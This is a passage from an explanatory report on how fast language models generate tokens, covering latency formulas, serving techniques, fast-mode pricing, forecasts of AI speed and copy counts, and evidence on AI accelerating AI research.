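- **Fixed delay** comes with every exchange between chips and every program the chip starts, however small the data. On an Nvidia server with eight H100 chips, one standard method of combining the chips' results takes 30 microseconds even for a single byte.

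If the model fits on one chip, arithmetic and memory reads matter most. The chip can do both at once, so the slower one sets the pace. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives this formula:

time per pass = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes each one takes up, B the memory bandwidth, b the batch size and C the number of operations per second. An H100 can read 3.3 trillion bytes and do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. For Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters of two bytes each, the formula gives:

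| Requests in the batch | Reading | Arithmetic | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 0.02 ms | 206 | 206 |
| 303 | 4.8 ms | 4.8 ms | 206 | 62,500 |
| 606 | 4.8 ms | 9.7 ms | 103 | 62,500 |

With one user, the chip spends 300 times as long reading parameters as it needs for the arithmetic, so small batches leave nearly all of its computing power unused. Adding users doesn't slow anyone's text until the two times are equal, at p × C ÷ (2 × B), or about 303 requests. Beyond that point, total output stops rising and everyone's text arrives more slowly.

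The formula leaves out the key-value cache, which is separate for each conversation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) includes it in a calculation for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. For every token, the rack reads 500 gigabytes of parameters once for the whole batch and about 0.28 gigabytes of cache for each user. Output stops rising at about 870 users with 8,000-token prompts and at 130 users with 25,000-token prompts.

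### Steinhardt's rule

Spreading a model over more chips shortens the pass because each chip has fewer parameters to read. In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt calculated that this could produce a surprisingly large speedup.

Suppose each chip holds a square block of one of the model's matrices, and arithmetic, memory reads and data transfer all take equally long. An operator then halves the height and width of the block and also halves the batch:

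- The arithmetic depends on height × width × batch, so it falls to an eighth.
- The parameters to read depend on height × width, so they fall to a quarter.
- The data to send depends on the side of the block × batch, so it also falls to a quarter.

The pass now takes a quarter of the time, so tokens arrive four times as fast, but each chip does arithmetic for only half of the pass. To serve the same users, the operator needs four times as many chips for each copy of the model and twice as many copies. The operator therefore uses eight times the hardware to produce four times as many tokens, and each token costs twice as much.

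In general, cutting the share of the chips' arithmetic capacity in use by a factor of k makes the model k² times as fast. If k is 10, a model that writes 50 tokens per second could write 5,000 at ten times the price. Erdil asks why, if the rule holds, nobody serves models at close to those speeds.

In measurements of the system that SemiAnalysis described, raising each user's speed tenfold cut each chip's output to one thirtieth. Under Steinhardt's rule, it would have fallen only to about a third. Steinhardt knew that fixed delays would eventually end the gains in speed, but left them out of the calculation.

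### Erdil's minimum time per token

Erdil's reply adds the fixed delay back in. When several chips share a matrix multiplication, each has only part of the result, and they must add the parts before the next multiplication can start. A standard model needs four such exchanges in every layer. In a simple arrangement, data travels twice around a ring of chips, one hop at a time. If the operator cuts the matrices evenly in both directions, each ring has about the square root of the total number of chips.

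Let D be the number of layers times the exchanges per layer times the delay per hop. Let M be the time one chip would need to read the whole model, and G the number of chips. Then:

time per token = 2 × D × (√G − 1) + M ÷ G

Adding chips shrinks the reading time but lengthens the delay, so there is a best number of chips even for a buyer with unlimited money. Setting the derivative to zero gives that number and the minimum time, provided M is larger than D:

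G = (M ÷ D)^(2/3)

minimum time per token = 3 × D^(2/3) × M^(1/3) − 2 × D

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and takes up about 141 gigabytes. With a delay of one microsecond per hop, D is 80 × 4 × 1, or 320 microseconds. M is 141 gigabytes ÷ 3.3 terabytes per second, or 42.8 milliseconds. The best number of chips is 26, and the minimum time in milliseconds is:

3 × 0.468 × 3.50 − 0.64 = 4.27

That is 234 tokens per second. Other numbers of chips do worse:

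| H100 chips | Delay | Reading | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 ms | 21.4 ms | 46 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 153 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 |

At the best setting, delay takes more time than reading from memory. In this example, doubling the memory bandwidth would raise the maximum to 307 tokens per second, while halving the delay per hop would raise it to 361. Adding layers slows the model more than widening them, because each new layer adds four exchanges.

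By the same formula, the fastest setting costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Erdil calls this unrealistic, because the formula assumes that chips can send any amount of data without taking extra time. Real operators have to shrink their batches to limit how much data the chips send, which makes fast service much more expensive.

One microsecond per hop is also optimistic. Erdil's more detailed model adds about four microseconds to start each program on a chip and at least 6.8 for each exchange. Over 320 exchanges, those two delays alone add up to 3.5 milliseconds. The maximum for Llama 3 70B then falls to 152 tokens per second, even with one-byte parameters instead of two-byte ones. The same calculation gives 105 for the V100 chip, so two generations of new hardware raised the top speed by only 45%.

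Later measurements support the emphasis on delay. Epoch AI fitted its own model to 111 real runs of Kimi K2.5 and found a fixed delay of about five milliseconds per pass, which would by itself limit a system to 200 passes per second. The five milliseconds also include other overheads, such as uneven work among the chips. SemiAnalysis calculated in August 2026 that the memory bandwidth of eight Nvidia B200 chips would allow 3,047 tokens per second for a single user of the model GLM-5. Such systems are far slower in practice, and SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to delay.

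### Speed and model size

Erdil also derives a rule of thumb from the formula that speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. For a large model, the minimum time is roughly proportional to D^(2/3) × M^(1/3). M grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In one well-known family of models, the number of layers, and therefore D, grows with the fourth root of the number of parameters. The minimum time therefore grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large should run at half the speed.

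Erdil checked the rule against the best times that Google researchers had measured in 2022 for three sizes of the model PaLM. The predictions here start from the smallest one:

| Parameters | Predicted time per token | Measured time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | (starting point) | 4 ms |
| 62 billion | 11 ms | 13 ms |
| 540 billion | 33 ms | 32 ms |

A second check used commercial services running on Nvidia chips. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the rule gives 135 for the 70-billion-parameter version, and the fastest service reached about 150. For a 405-billion-parameter Llama, the rule gives 56, which Erdil found consistent with the speeds available.

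The close fit is partly luck. Erdil notes that the formula leaves out several things that should slow large models down more than it predicts, but that these seem to cancel out in practice. The formula also covers only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and many leading open models are no longer dense.

### How newer systems go faster

Two systems have generated more than 1,000 tokens per second for one user on eight ordinary Nvidia-type chips, running models far larger than Llama 3 70B. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* describes a 400-billion-parameter model, whose speed Artificial Analysis measured independently. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports the same speed for a trillion-parameter model. Both systems combine several techniques, each affecting a different part of Erdil's formula.

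**Speculative decoding** produces several tokens per pass, so it divides the whole time per pass, delay included, among them. If the large model accepts each guess with probability α and the small model makes γ guesses, Erdil's average time per token is:

(1 − α) × (large model's time + γ × small model's time) ÷ (1 − α^γ)

Llama 3 8B could guess tokens for Llama 3 70B. By Erdil's simple formula, the smaller model can generate at most 966 tokens per second, or about one guess per millisecond. With five guesses and an 80% chance of accepting each, the average time per token falls from 4.3 to 2.8 milliseconds, or about 355 tokens per second. More guesses would not help, because the smaller model also generates them one at a time.

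Xiaomi's system removes that obstacle with a small model that guesses a whole block of tokens in one pass. On programming tasks, the large model produces an average of 6.3 tokens per pass. If the 1,000 tokens per second refer to programming, the large model makes about 160 passes per second, or one every 6.3 milliseconds. That is longer than Erdil's minimum time per pass for Llama 3 70B, so the record does not contradict the idea that such a minimum exists.

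The speedup depends on how predictable the text is. Xiaomi reports 5.56 tokens per pass for mathematics and 4.29 for agent tasks, and says ordinary conversation yields fewer. At the same rate of passes, agent tasks would run at about 680 tokens per second. As with other speculative decoding, answer quality should not change.

**Sparse models** contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. This reduces both the amount of arithmetic and the number of parameters to read. In Erdil's detailed model, DeepSeek-V3 reaches 215 tokens per second with speculative decoding, while the dense Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer total parameters, reaches 122.

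The saving in memory reads shrinks as more users share the machine, because different users' tokens need different experts. If a model uses one expert in 32 for each token and the choices are random, the share of experts it has to read for b requests is:

1 − (31 ÷ 32)^b

This gives 3% for one request, 27% for ten and 96% for 100. Sparse models are therefore especially fast when one user has the machine to themselves. A sparse model usually has no dense version to compare its answers with, so a buyer has to judge its quality as they would any other model's.

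**Lower precision** reduces the bytes per parameter, and therefore M. The minimum time depends on the cube root of M, so halving the precision makes the model only about 26% faster. In Erdil's detailed model, efficient setups for Llama 3 70B run at 83 tokens per second with 16-bit parameters, 99 with 8-bit and 122 with 4-bit. The gain can be larger if the smaller model fits on a single chip or server.

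NVIDIA and Xiaomi, which both set speed records, checked whether lower precision had made the answers worse. According to NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis found that the 8-bit Llama 4 Maverick matched the 16-bit version on four tests of mathematics, science and programming. Xiaomi found that using 4-bit numbers throughout its model made it worse at reasoning and programming. It therefore used them only in the experts, which hold most of the parameters, and trained the model to tolerate them. In Xiaomi's own tests, the resulting model scored about the same as the 8-bit version.

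**Fused programs** cut the fixed delay. A chip normally runs a forward pass as a long series of small programs, called kernels, and loses a few microseconds between them. *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) describes merging an entire one-billion-parameter Llama into a single kernel. For one user, the merged version ran about 50% faster than the best existing software. TileRT, the program behind Xiaomi's record, also keeps one kernel running throughout and fetches the next parameters while the chip is still calculating. The model's calculations stay essentially the same, so the main risk to quality is programming errors.

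**On-chip memory** raises the memory bandwidth B. The chipmaker Groq stores parameters on the processor itself, which can read them at up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as fast as an H100. Erdil found that Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia chips. This is consistent with the formula, in which speed grows with the cube root of B, since the cube root of 24 is 2.9. Each Groq chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so the 16-bit version of Llama 3 70B would need more than 600 of them.

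Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Keeping more of the model on one chip probably also reduces the delay between processors. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) says GPT-5.6 Sol runs on these chips at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed.

The evidence on quality comes from the maker, Cerebras. Its *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports that the fast version finished the office tasks of GDPval 5.6 times sooner than the standard one, with no loss of quality. If the model ran 14 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that other steps took about 12% of the original time. Cerebras also compared the fast version with Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. The fast version finished in 11 hours and Claude Fable 5 in 78, with similar accuracy. Because these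 are different models, the comparison cannot show whether running faster reduced Sol's quality.

A model that runs fast on special hardware may not be the company's best. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark writes more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, but the technology news site Neowin reports that it is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex.

**Text diffusion** reduces the number of passes because the model fills in many tokens at each one. Each pass needs more arithmetic, but a chip serving a single user has ample spare capacity for it. Mercury 2.5 works this way and reached 1,178 tokens per second, but without an intelligence score, we can't tell how much quality it gives up for that speed. Xiaomi uses diffusion more cautiously. *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-FP4-DFlash* describes the system's small guessing model as a diffusion model, and the large model can reject its mistakes.

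### The price of fast modes

Several companies sell the same model at more than one speed. Steinhardt's rule makes a useful yardstick for their prices, since it implies that the cost per token rises with the square root of the speed:

| Service | Speed compared with standard | Price compared with standard | Price by Steinhardt's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode at launch | 2.5× | up to 6× | 1.6× |
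| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to 2.5× | 2× | 1.6× |
| Xiaomi UltraSpeed, two-week trial | about 10× | 3× | 3.2× |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* gives the launch price, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the newer one. The newer model's extra charge for a given gain in speed was much lower. Prices also reflect competition and scarce capacity, so the near match in the last row is weak evidence for the rule. Xiaomi's price was promotional, and the company had to ration access.

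OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list, shows a wider range for GPT-6.2 Astra. A million output tokens cost $40 at standard speed and $80 in fast mode. Ultrafast mode costs $120 until the end of February 2027 and $240 after that. Customers who allow two hours for the work pay 30% less, and those who allow eight hours pay 40% less.

These prices imply a value for the user's time. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second at $40 per million, and the user needs 10,000 tokens:

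| Mode | Assumed speed | Time | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 200 s | $0.40 |
| Fast | 125 | 80 s | $0.80 |
| Ultrafast, at six times the standard price | 700 | 14 s | $2.40 |

Moving from standard to fast costs 40 cents and saves two minutes, which is $12 per hour saved. Moving from fast to ultrafast costs another $1.60 and saves 66 seconds, or about $88 per hour saved. For someone whose time is worth $50 an hour and who has nothing else to do while waiting, fast mode is worth the money but ultrafast is not. At the temporary price of $120 per million tokens, moving from fast to ultrafast costs about $22 per hour saved, so ultrafast would be worth it too.

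The calculation leaves out the prompt, which also costs more in the faster modes. Anthropic's *Fast mode* says the gain is mainly in output speed rather than time to first token. A user who sends a long document and wants a one-line answer would therefore pay the higher price for the whole document and save little time.

OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, but guarantees business customers only 80 tokens per second. OpenAI's figures for Ultrafast mode imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second, so the guaranteed speed is only about 1.5 times the standard. The guarantee also applies to the median request, so up to half of requests could be slower.

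### Remaining routes to lower delay

How much further these times could fall is a matter of speculation. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern Branwen starts from a test in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama on Cerebras chips wrote 1,500 tokens per second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. Branwen then lists ten ways to make such a task faster:

1. Design programming languages that need fewer tokens.
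2. Stop a pass early when the answer is already clear, or prepare replies to a user's likely answers in advance.
3. Shorten the model's reasoning.
4. Train the model to do that reasoning in a few passes.
5. Shrink the model, for example by merging several layers into one.
6. Run the chips at higher clock speeds with better cooling.
7. Build more specialized chips.
8. Build the model's parameters permanently into the chip.
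9. Retrain the model as one mass of logic gates without separate layers.
10. Use different hardware, such as chips that compute with light.

The first four mostly reduce the number of passes, while most of the others shorten each pass. Merging layers is promising under Erdil's formula because it removes whole exchanges. Higher clock speeds would help a system less if it spends most of its time waiting for data.

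Branwen would not be surprised if all ten together cut the task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10 milliseconds, a factor of 150. Nobody has combined them, and the gains might not multiply, because a model with very short reasoning may need its full size to stay accurate. A chip with built-in parameters would also be useless for the next model.

Branwen also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs within milliseconds. A message to a distant server and back can take 100 milliseconds, so most of the user's wait would be for the network.

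## Forecasting speed and what it will accomplish

Anyone forecasting how fast AI systems will run has to predict both what the hardware will allow and what companies will choose to do with it. A company with a better chip can run the same model faster, run a larger model at the old speed, or serve more customers.

### The steps of a speed forecast

A forecaster can deal with these choices one at a time:

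1. **Start from a measured speed.** The figure should be tokens per second for one request, with the model, hardware and load stated.
2. **Adjust for model size.** By Erdil's rule, a model twice as large runs 1.4 times slower. Steinhardt measured a slightly steeper effect in 2023, in a family of small open models, where doubling the size slowed the model by a factor of 1.5.
3. **Adjust for hardware.** Extra memory bandwidth helps less when delays between chips also limit the speed.
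4. **Adjust for technique.** Speculative decoding, sparse models and lower precision all belong here.
5. **Choose how much total output to give up for more speed.**
6. **Convert to a human ratio.** The forecaster divides by a human rate and states which one.

For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote 67 tokens per second in early November 2026. Suppose its successor has twice as many parameters and runs on chips with 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Dean expected that increase in bandwidth between Nvidia's B200 and a chip planned for 2027. Speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth in the low forecast, as in Erdil's formula for the minimum time per token, and in proportion to bandwidth in the high forecast.

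| Step | Low case (tokens per second) | High case (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured speed | 67 | 67 |
| Twice as many parameters | 47 | 47 |
| 2.4 times the bandwidth | 63 | 114 |
| Techniques that add 50% | 95 | 171 |
| Fast mode at 2.5 times the speed | 238 | 426 |

Forecasters have used human rates from 1.7 to 13.3 tokens per second. Depending on the human rate and the hardware, the successor would run at 18 to 256 times human speed. The choice of human rate changes this estimate by a factor of about eight, compared with 1.8 for the uncertainty about hardware.

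To predict when the model will finish a task, a forecaster must also estimate how many tokens it will need and how much time it will spend on tools.

### Three forecasts compared with late 2026

In 2023, Steinhardt forecast the speed of language models in 2030. The forecast started from an April 2023 test in which GPT-4 counted upward from one and produced 493 tokens per minute. Steinhardt put the human rate at 500 tokens per minute, so GPT-4 was about as fast as a person.

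Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, or 42 tokens per second, with a 50% chance of a speed between 0.5 and 20 times human speed. After more than ten hours of studying trends, Steinhardt could not tell whether larger models would slow AI systems down more than better hardware would speed them up, so the median rests mostly on a guess that customers would gain little from anything faster. By the k² rule, an operator could also pay five times as much per token to run the forecast system 25 times faster, at 125 times human speed, or about 1,040 tokens per second.

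Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about the end of 2027, and estimated how many of them the available chips could run:

1. Tens of millions of chips, each comparable to Nvidia's A100, rent for about $1 per hour.
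2. At GPT-4 Turbo's price, a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens, so the chips produce about a trillion tokens per hour.
3. A person thinks at 100 tokens per minute, or 6,000 per hour, so a trillion tokens equal the work of roughly 200 million people.
4. Half of the chips are needed for experiments, which leaves 100 million.

Aschenbrenner then applied Steinhardt's rule. If the copies start at five times human speed, the company could instead run about one million of them at 100 times human speed.

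The last step seems to count the initial speed twice. The 100 million is a number of human-equivalents, so if each copy already works five times as fast as a person, there are only 20 million copies. Speeding them up by a factor of 20 leaves about 220,000 copies, not a million. Aschenbrenner was estimating only roughly, and he also expected the automated researchers to find new methods that would soon let all 100 million run at 100 times human speed.

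The AI 2027 compute forecast, which Dean published in 2025, projects 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in the first quarter of 2027 and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second in the fourth. The forecast's summary instead gives a million copies at 50 times human speed for the end of that year, although 430 tokens per second is only about 32 times human speed by the same measure.

Each forecast uses a different human rate, so their ratios are not comparable until they are converted to tokens per second. The last column applies each rate to GPT-6 Astra's 67 tokens per second:

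| Forecast | Human rate (tokens per second) | Forecast ratio | Forecast speed (tokens per second) | GPT-6 Astra's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, for 2030 | 8.3 | 5 | 42 | 8 |
| Aschenbrenner, soon after automation | 1.7 | 100 | 167 | 40 |
| Dean, for early 2027 | 13.3 | 17 | 230 | 5 |

Aschenbrenner's "100 times human speed" is slower than Dean's 17 times.

Steinhardt's median now looks too low. Most leading models had passed 42 tokens per second by late 2026, more than three years early. The fastest systems had reached about 1,000, close to the figure for the expensive option. The forecast could still be right if the models of 2030 are much larger and slower.

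The speed Aschenbrenner forecast was also within reach by late 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote 165 tokens per second at standard speed, and OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750. But the automated researchers he forecast did not yet exist. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model.

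Dean's forecast is not due until early 2027, and it will be hard to check even then because it concerns models a company runs internally for its own research. Public services show that 230 tokens per second is achievable, but they don't show how many copies a company runs at that speed.

### How many copies does speed cost?

Dean also worked out what an AI company would give up to run its models faster. The calculation assumes 1,000 hypothetical specialised chips for 2027, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The chips run a model with ten trillion parameters, which takes up five terabytes at 4-bit precision.

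To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on every chip. After some overhead, each chip has 11 terabytes left for the key-value cache, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of text each. Every pass reads the parameters and the cache, which together take up 16 terabytes, so a chip can make 720 ÷ 16 = 45 passes per second. The 1,000 chips therefore run 440,000 copies, each at 45 tokens per second.

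To make each copy as fast as possible, the company spreads the model over each group of ten chips and runs only ten copies per group. A pass now reads about 5.3 terabytes at a combined 7,200 terabytes per second. That gives 1,000 copies in total, each running at about 1,350 tokens per second.

The projection for early 2027 lies between these extremes. Four chips that share the model and run 300 copies would read 12.5 terabytes per pass and make 230 passes per second. Dean expected the company to have about 4,000 such chips for this purpose, which gives exactly the projected 300,000 copies. The table scales this down to 1,000 chips and adds the output that Steinhardt's rule would predict, starting from the slowest setting:

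| Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second | Total by Steinhardt's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million | (starting point) |
| 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million | 8.8 million |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million | 3.6 million |

From the top row to the bottom, each copy becomes 30 times as fast and total output falls by a factor of about 15. Under Steinhardt's rule, output would fall by a factor of the square root of 30, or about 5.5.

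The two methods also differ on the speeds at which output is lost. In Dean's calculation, the first fivefold gain in speed reduces output by only 13%, and nearly all of the loss comes at higher speeds, because running fewer copies leaves less cache to read but just as many parameters. The cache still makes up 60% of what the chips read at 230 tokens per second, but only 5% at 1,350, when the chips spend nearly all their time reading parameters for a handful of copies. Steinhardt's rule instead describes chips limited equally by arithmetic, memory and data transfer.

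Dean assumed that communication between chips would not slow them down, which is probably too optimistic for the fastest setting. The hypothetical model has 250 layers. With four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop, Erdil's simple formula adds 4.3 milliseconds to each pass on ten chips, which cuts the speed from 1,350 to about 200 tokens per second. The four-chip arrangement would fall from 230 to about 160. Speculative decoding could recover some of the lost speed, but the fastest setting would then cost far more than Dean's figures suggest.

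One of Steinhardt's estimates has a similar oversight. Steinhardt calculated that the computing used to train a 2030 model could also run 1.8 million copies at five times human speed for 2.4 months, doing 1.8 million years of human work. At 125 times human speed, Steinhardt estimated, the same amount of computing could do 360,000 years of work in three days, but this would require 25 times as many machines. By Steinhardt's rule, machines that can run 1.8 million copies at the lower speed can run only 14,400 at the higher one. Those copies would do 14,400 years of work in three days and would need 2.4 months to do 360,000.

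### Work that needs speed and work that needs copies

Whether a company should give up copies for speed depends on how the work is arranged. The table compares the two extremes of Dean's trade-off, taking the speeds at face value, on three imaginary jobs:

| Job | 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second | 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning, 10 million tokens long | 2.6 days | 2.1 hours |
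| 440,000 separate reports of 10,000 tokens each | 3.7 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Ten one-day experiments in a row, each followed by 100,000 tokens of analysis | 10.3 days | 10.0 days |

The steps of a long proof may have to be done in order if each result suggests what to prove next. The same is true of finding a bug when each test determines what the programmer tries next. Extra copies of an AI system would help only if one of them happened to find a way to finish in fewer steps.

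The slow copies do much better on the reports, because they don't need to communicate with each other. Checking a large program for security flaws is similar, because each copy can inspect a different file. The choice hardly matters for the experiments, because even an infinitely fast model would need ten days unless it could learn enough from each experiment to skip some of the others.

Steinhardt expected AI to speed up mathematics more than most fields because mathematics needs no laboratory and computers can check proofs. Research that depends on growing cells or surveying people would gain less, since cells would not grow faster and people would not answer faster.

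Most large projects mix these kinds of work. AI Futures (2025), the forecasting group behind AI 2027, built a model of AI progress that compares the effect of faster programmers with the effect of more programmers. At the settings of one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, multiplying programmers' speed by some factor has about the same effect as multiplying their number by the square of that factor, so making them ten times as fast is about equivalent to having 100 times as many.

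This rule favours the middle setting in Dean's trade-off. If 45 tokens per second is normal speed, the 75,000 copies at 230 tokens per second are worth about two million normal ones (75,000 × 5.1² ≈ 1.96 million). The 1,000 fastest copies are worth 900,000, and the slowest setting is worth 440,000. This ranking is uncertain because nobody has tested the rule on teams of this size, but it suggests why a company might stop well short of the top speed even for work that benefits from speed.

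### Bottlenecks in AI research

Forecasters pay most attention to AI research because faster research could produce better AI, which would speed up the research again. AI researchers mostly think, write code and run experiments on computers. A faster model shortens the thinking and coding, but a training run takes the same time on the same chips whether a person or a model designed the run.

Aschenbrenner considers this shortage of computing the most important obstacle, but argues that automated researchers could get at least ten times as much out of the same chips:

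- They would make fewer mistakes. Colleagues at AI companies told Aschenbrenner that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would save three to ten times the computing on most projects. At 100 times human speed, a month of checking the code before an experiment would take about seven hours.
- Small experiments can lead to large advances. Researchers trained the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on eight chips in a few days.
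- Some experiments would be unnecessary. An intern at a leading AI company told Aschenbrenner that a senior colleague could often predict the results of proposed experiments without running them. An AI system that had studied every earlier experiment might do this better.
- More efficient models would free up chips for further experiments.

James Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, objected that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading companies. If adding researchers sped up progress so much, these academics should have had a larger effect. The comparison is imperfect because academics lack the companies' code, chips and staff. But that also supports Bradbury's point, since it suggests that people without enough computing power achieve little.

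Partial automation causes another bottleneck. If AI does 70% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 3.3 times. Aschenbrenner accepts this and guesses that the last tasks to be automated might delay full automation by a couple of years.

Dean also assumes that computing will be scarce. The imagined company in the forecast uses only 6% of its computing to run AI researchers, because additional researchers would lack the computing to test their ideas. The share it uses for experiments rises from 14% to 35% during 2027.

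In the same forecast, AI speeds up research progress fourfold in early 2027 and 2,000-fold by the end of the year. Over that period the AI researchers become only 1.9 times as fast and twice as numerous, so nearly all of the projected acceleration must come from their getting better at research.

AI Futures reached a similar view with its newer model. As coding takes less effort, further improvements in coding matter less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Progress then depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Extra speed would help with this only if thinking longer leads to better choices. Kokotajlo notes that the computing bottleneck is an assumption of the model, and wants to examine limits on serial speed more carefully.

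### Estimates of how much extra labour helps

Economists often describe two inputs that depend on each other with a formula like this one:

rate of progress = labour^a × computing^(1 − a)

Labour here means work by both people and AI. The exponent a measures how much extra labour speeds up progress when computing stays the same. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats labour and computing as about equally important, which makes a about 0.5. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which a is 0.55. Aschenbrenner gives no formula, but guesses that a million times more research effort would make progress ten times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.17.

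| Estimate | a | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (implied) | 0.17 | 1.5× | 10× |
| Cotra | 0.5 | 3.2× | 1,000× |
| Greenblatt, used by Tadepalli | 0.55 | 3.5× | 2,000× |

The last column shows why Aschenbrenner calls the tenfold guess conservative. It also shows a weakness of the formula. With any of these exponents, enough labour would produce unlimited progress on a single chip, so the formula is more believable for a tenfold increase than for a millionfold one.

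Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a one-time increase in labour speeds up progress only temporarily, and sustaining the faster pace takes ever more labour. AI Futures found that it had neglected this effect in its earlier model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment provides some evidence about how much AI already speeds up AI research. It concerns how quickly Anthropic's models improve, not how quickly they run.

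*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

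The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Chan and Huamani add that it might be too high because the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and because Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that a lasting acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are included.

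METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the view that a shortage of computing power has already made extra research labour useless. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how close any of them is to slowing progress.

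Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, used the formula to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers:

1. Capabilities are improving twice as fast overall. Part of that improvement comes from growth in training compute, which did not speed up enough to explain the change, so progress in software must be about two to three times as fast.
2. With a equal to 0.5, the increase in labour is the square of that, or four to nine times.
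3. After months of faster progress, the remaining ideas are harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain from AI, although people often misjudge how much AI helps them. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving every researcher ten days of work per calendar day, which is worth more than turning each researcher into a team of ten.

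The speed gain in this comparison could come from improvements other than models that run faster. A model that wrote at last year's speed but made half as many mistakes would also save its users time. Cotra's calculation combines all of these effects into one figure, so it cannot show how much doubling the tokens per second would add.

Tadepalli argues that the estimate overstates AI's contribution. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. With Greenblatt's exponents, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much labour if experiment compute stays the same, but only 2.5 times as much of each if both grow together. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. METR had confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli's argument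 concerns the compute used for research. The argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, so the company's actual spending on experiments would be a better test.

### Speed requirements in AI milestones

Some forecasts of AI progress include speed in the definition of the event they predict. The main milestone in AI 2027's forecasts was the "superhuman coder". To qualify, an AI system has to be as productive as an AI company's programming staff would be if the staff were 30 times as large and every programmer were as good as the company's best one and worked 30 times as fast.

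A system that programs as well as the best human but only ten times as fast could still reach the milestone by running more copies. Under AI Futures' rule, a system that is a third as fast needs nine times as many copies, so this one would need 270 for each programmer instead of 30. Faster or cheaper chips could therefore bring the milestone forward by years, even if the system got no better at programming.

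AI Futures has since moved to a different main milestone, the "automated coder". This system only has to replace a company's human programmers, matching the productivity they would have without AI, while using at most 5% of the company's computing. The definition has no speed multiple, but the computing limit still excludes systems too slow and expensive to do the work. The group made a similar change to its "superhuman AI researcher", which once had to match the best researchers at 30 times their speed and 30 times their number, and now has to match them at their normal speed and number.

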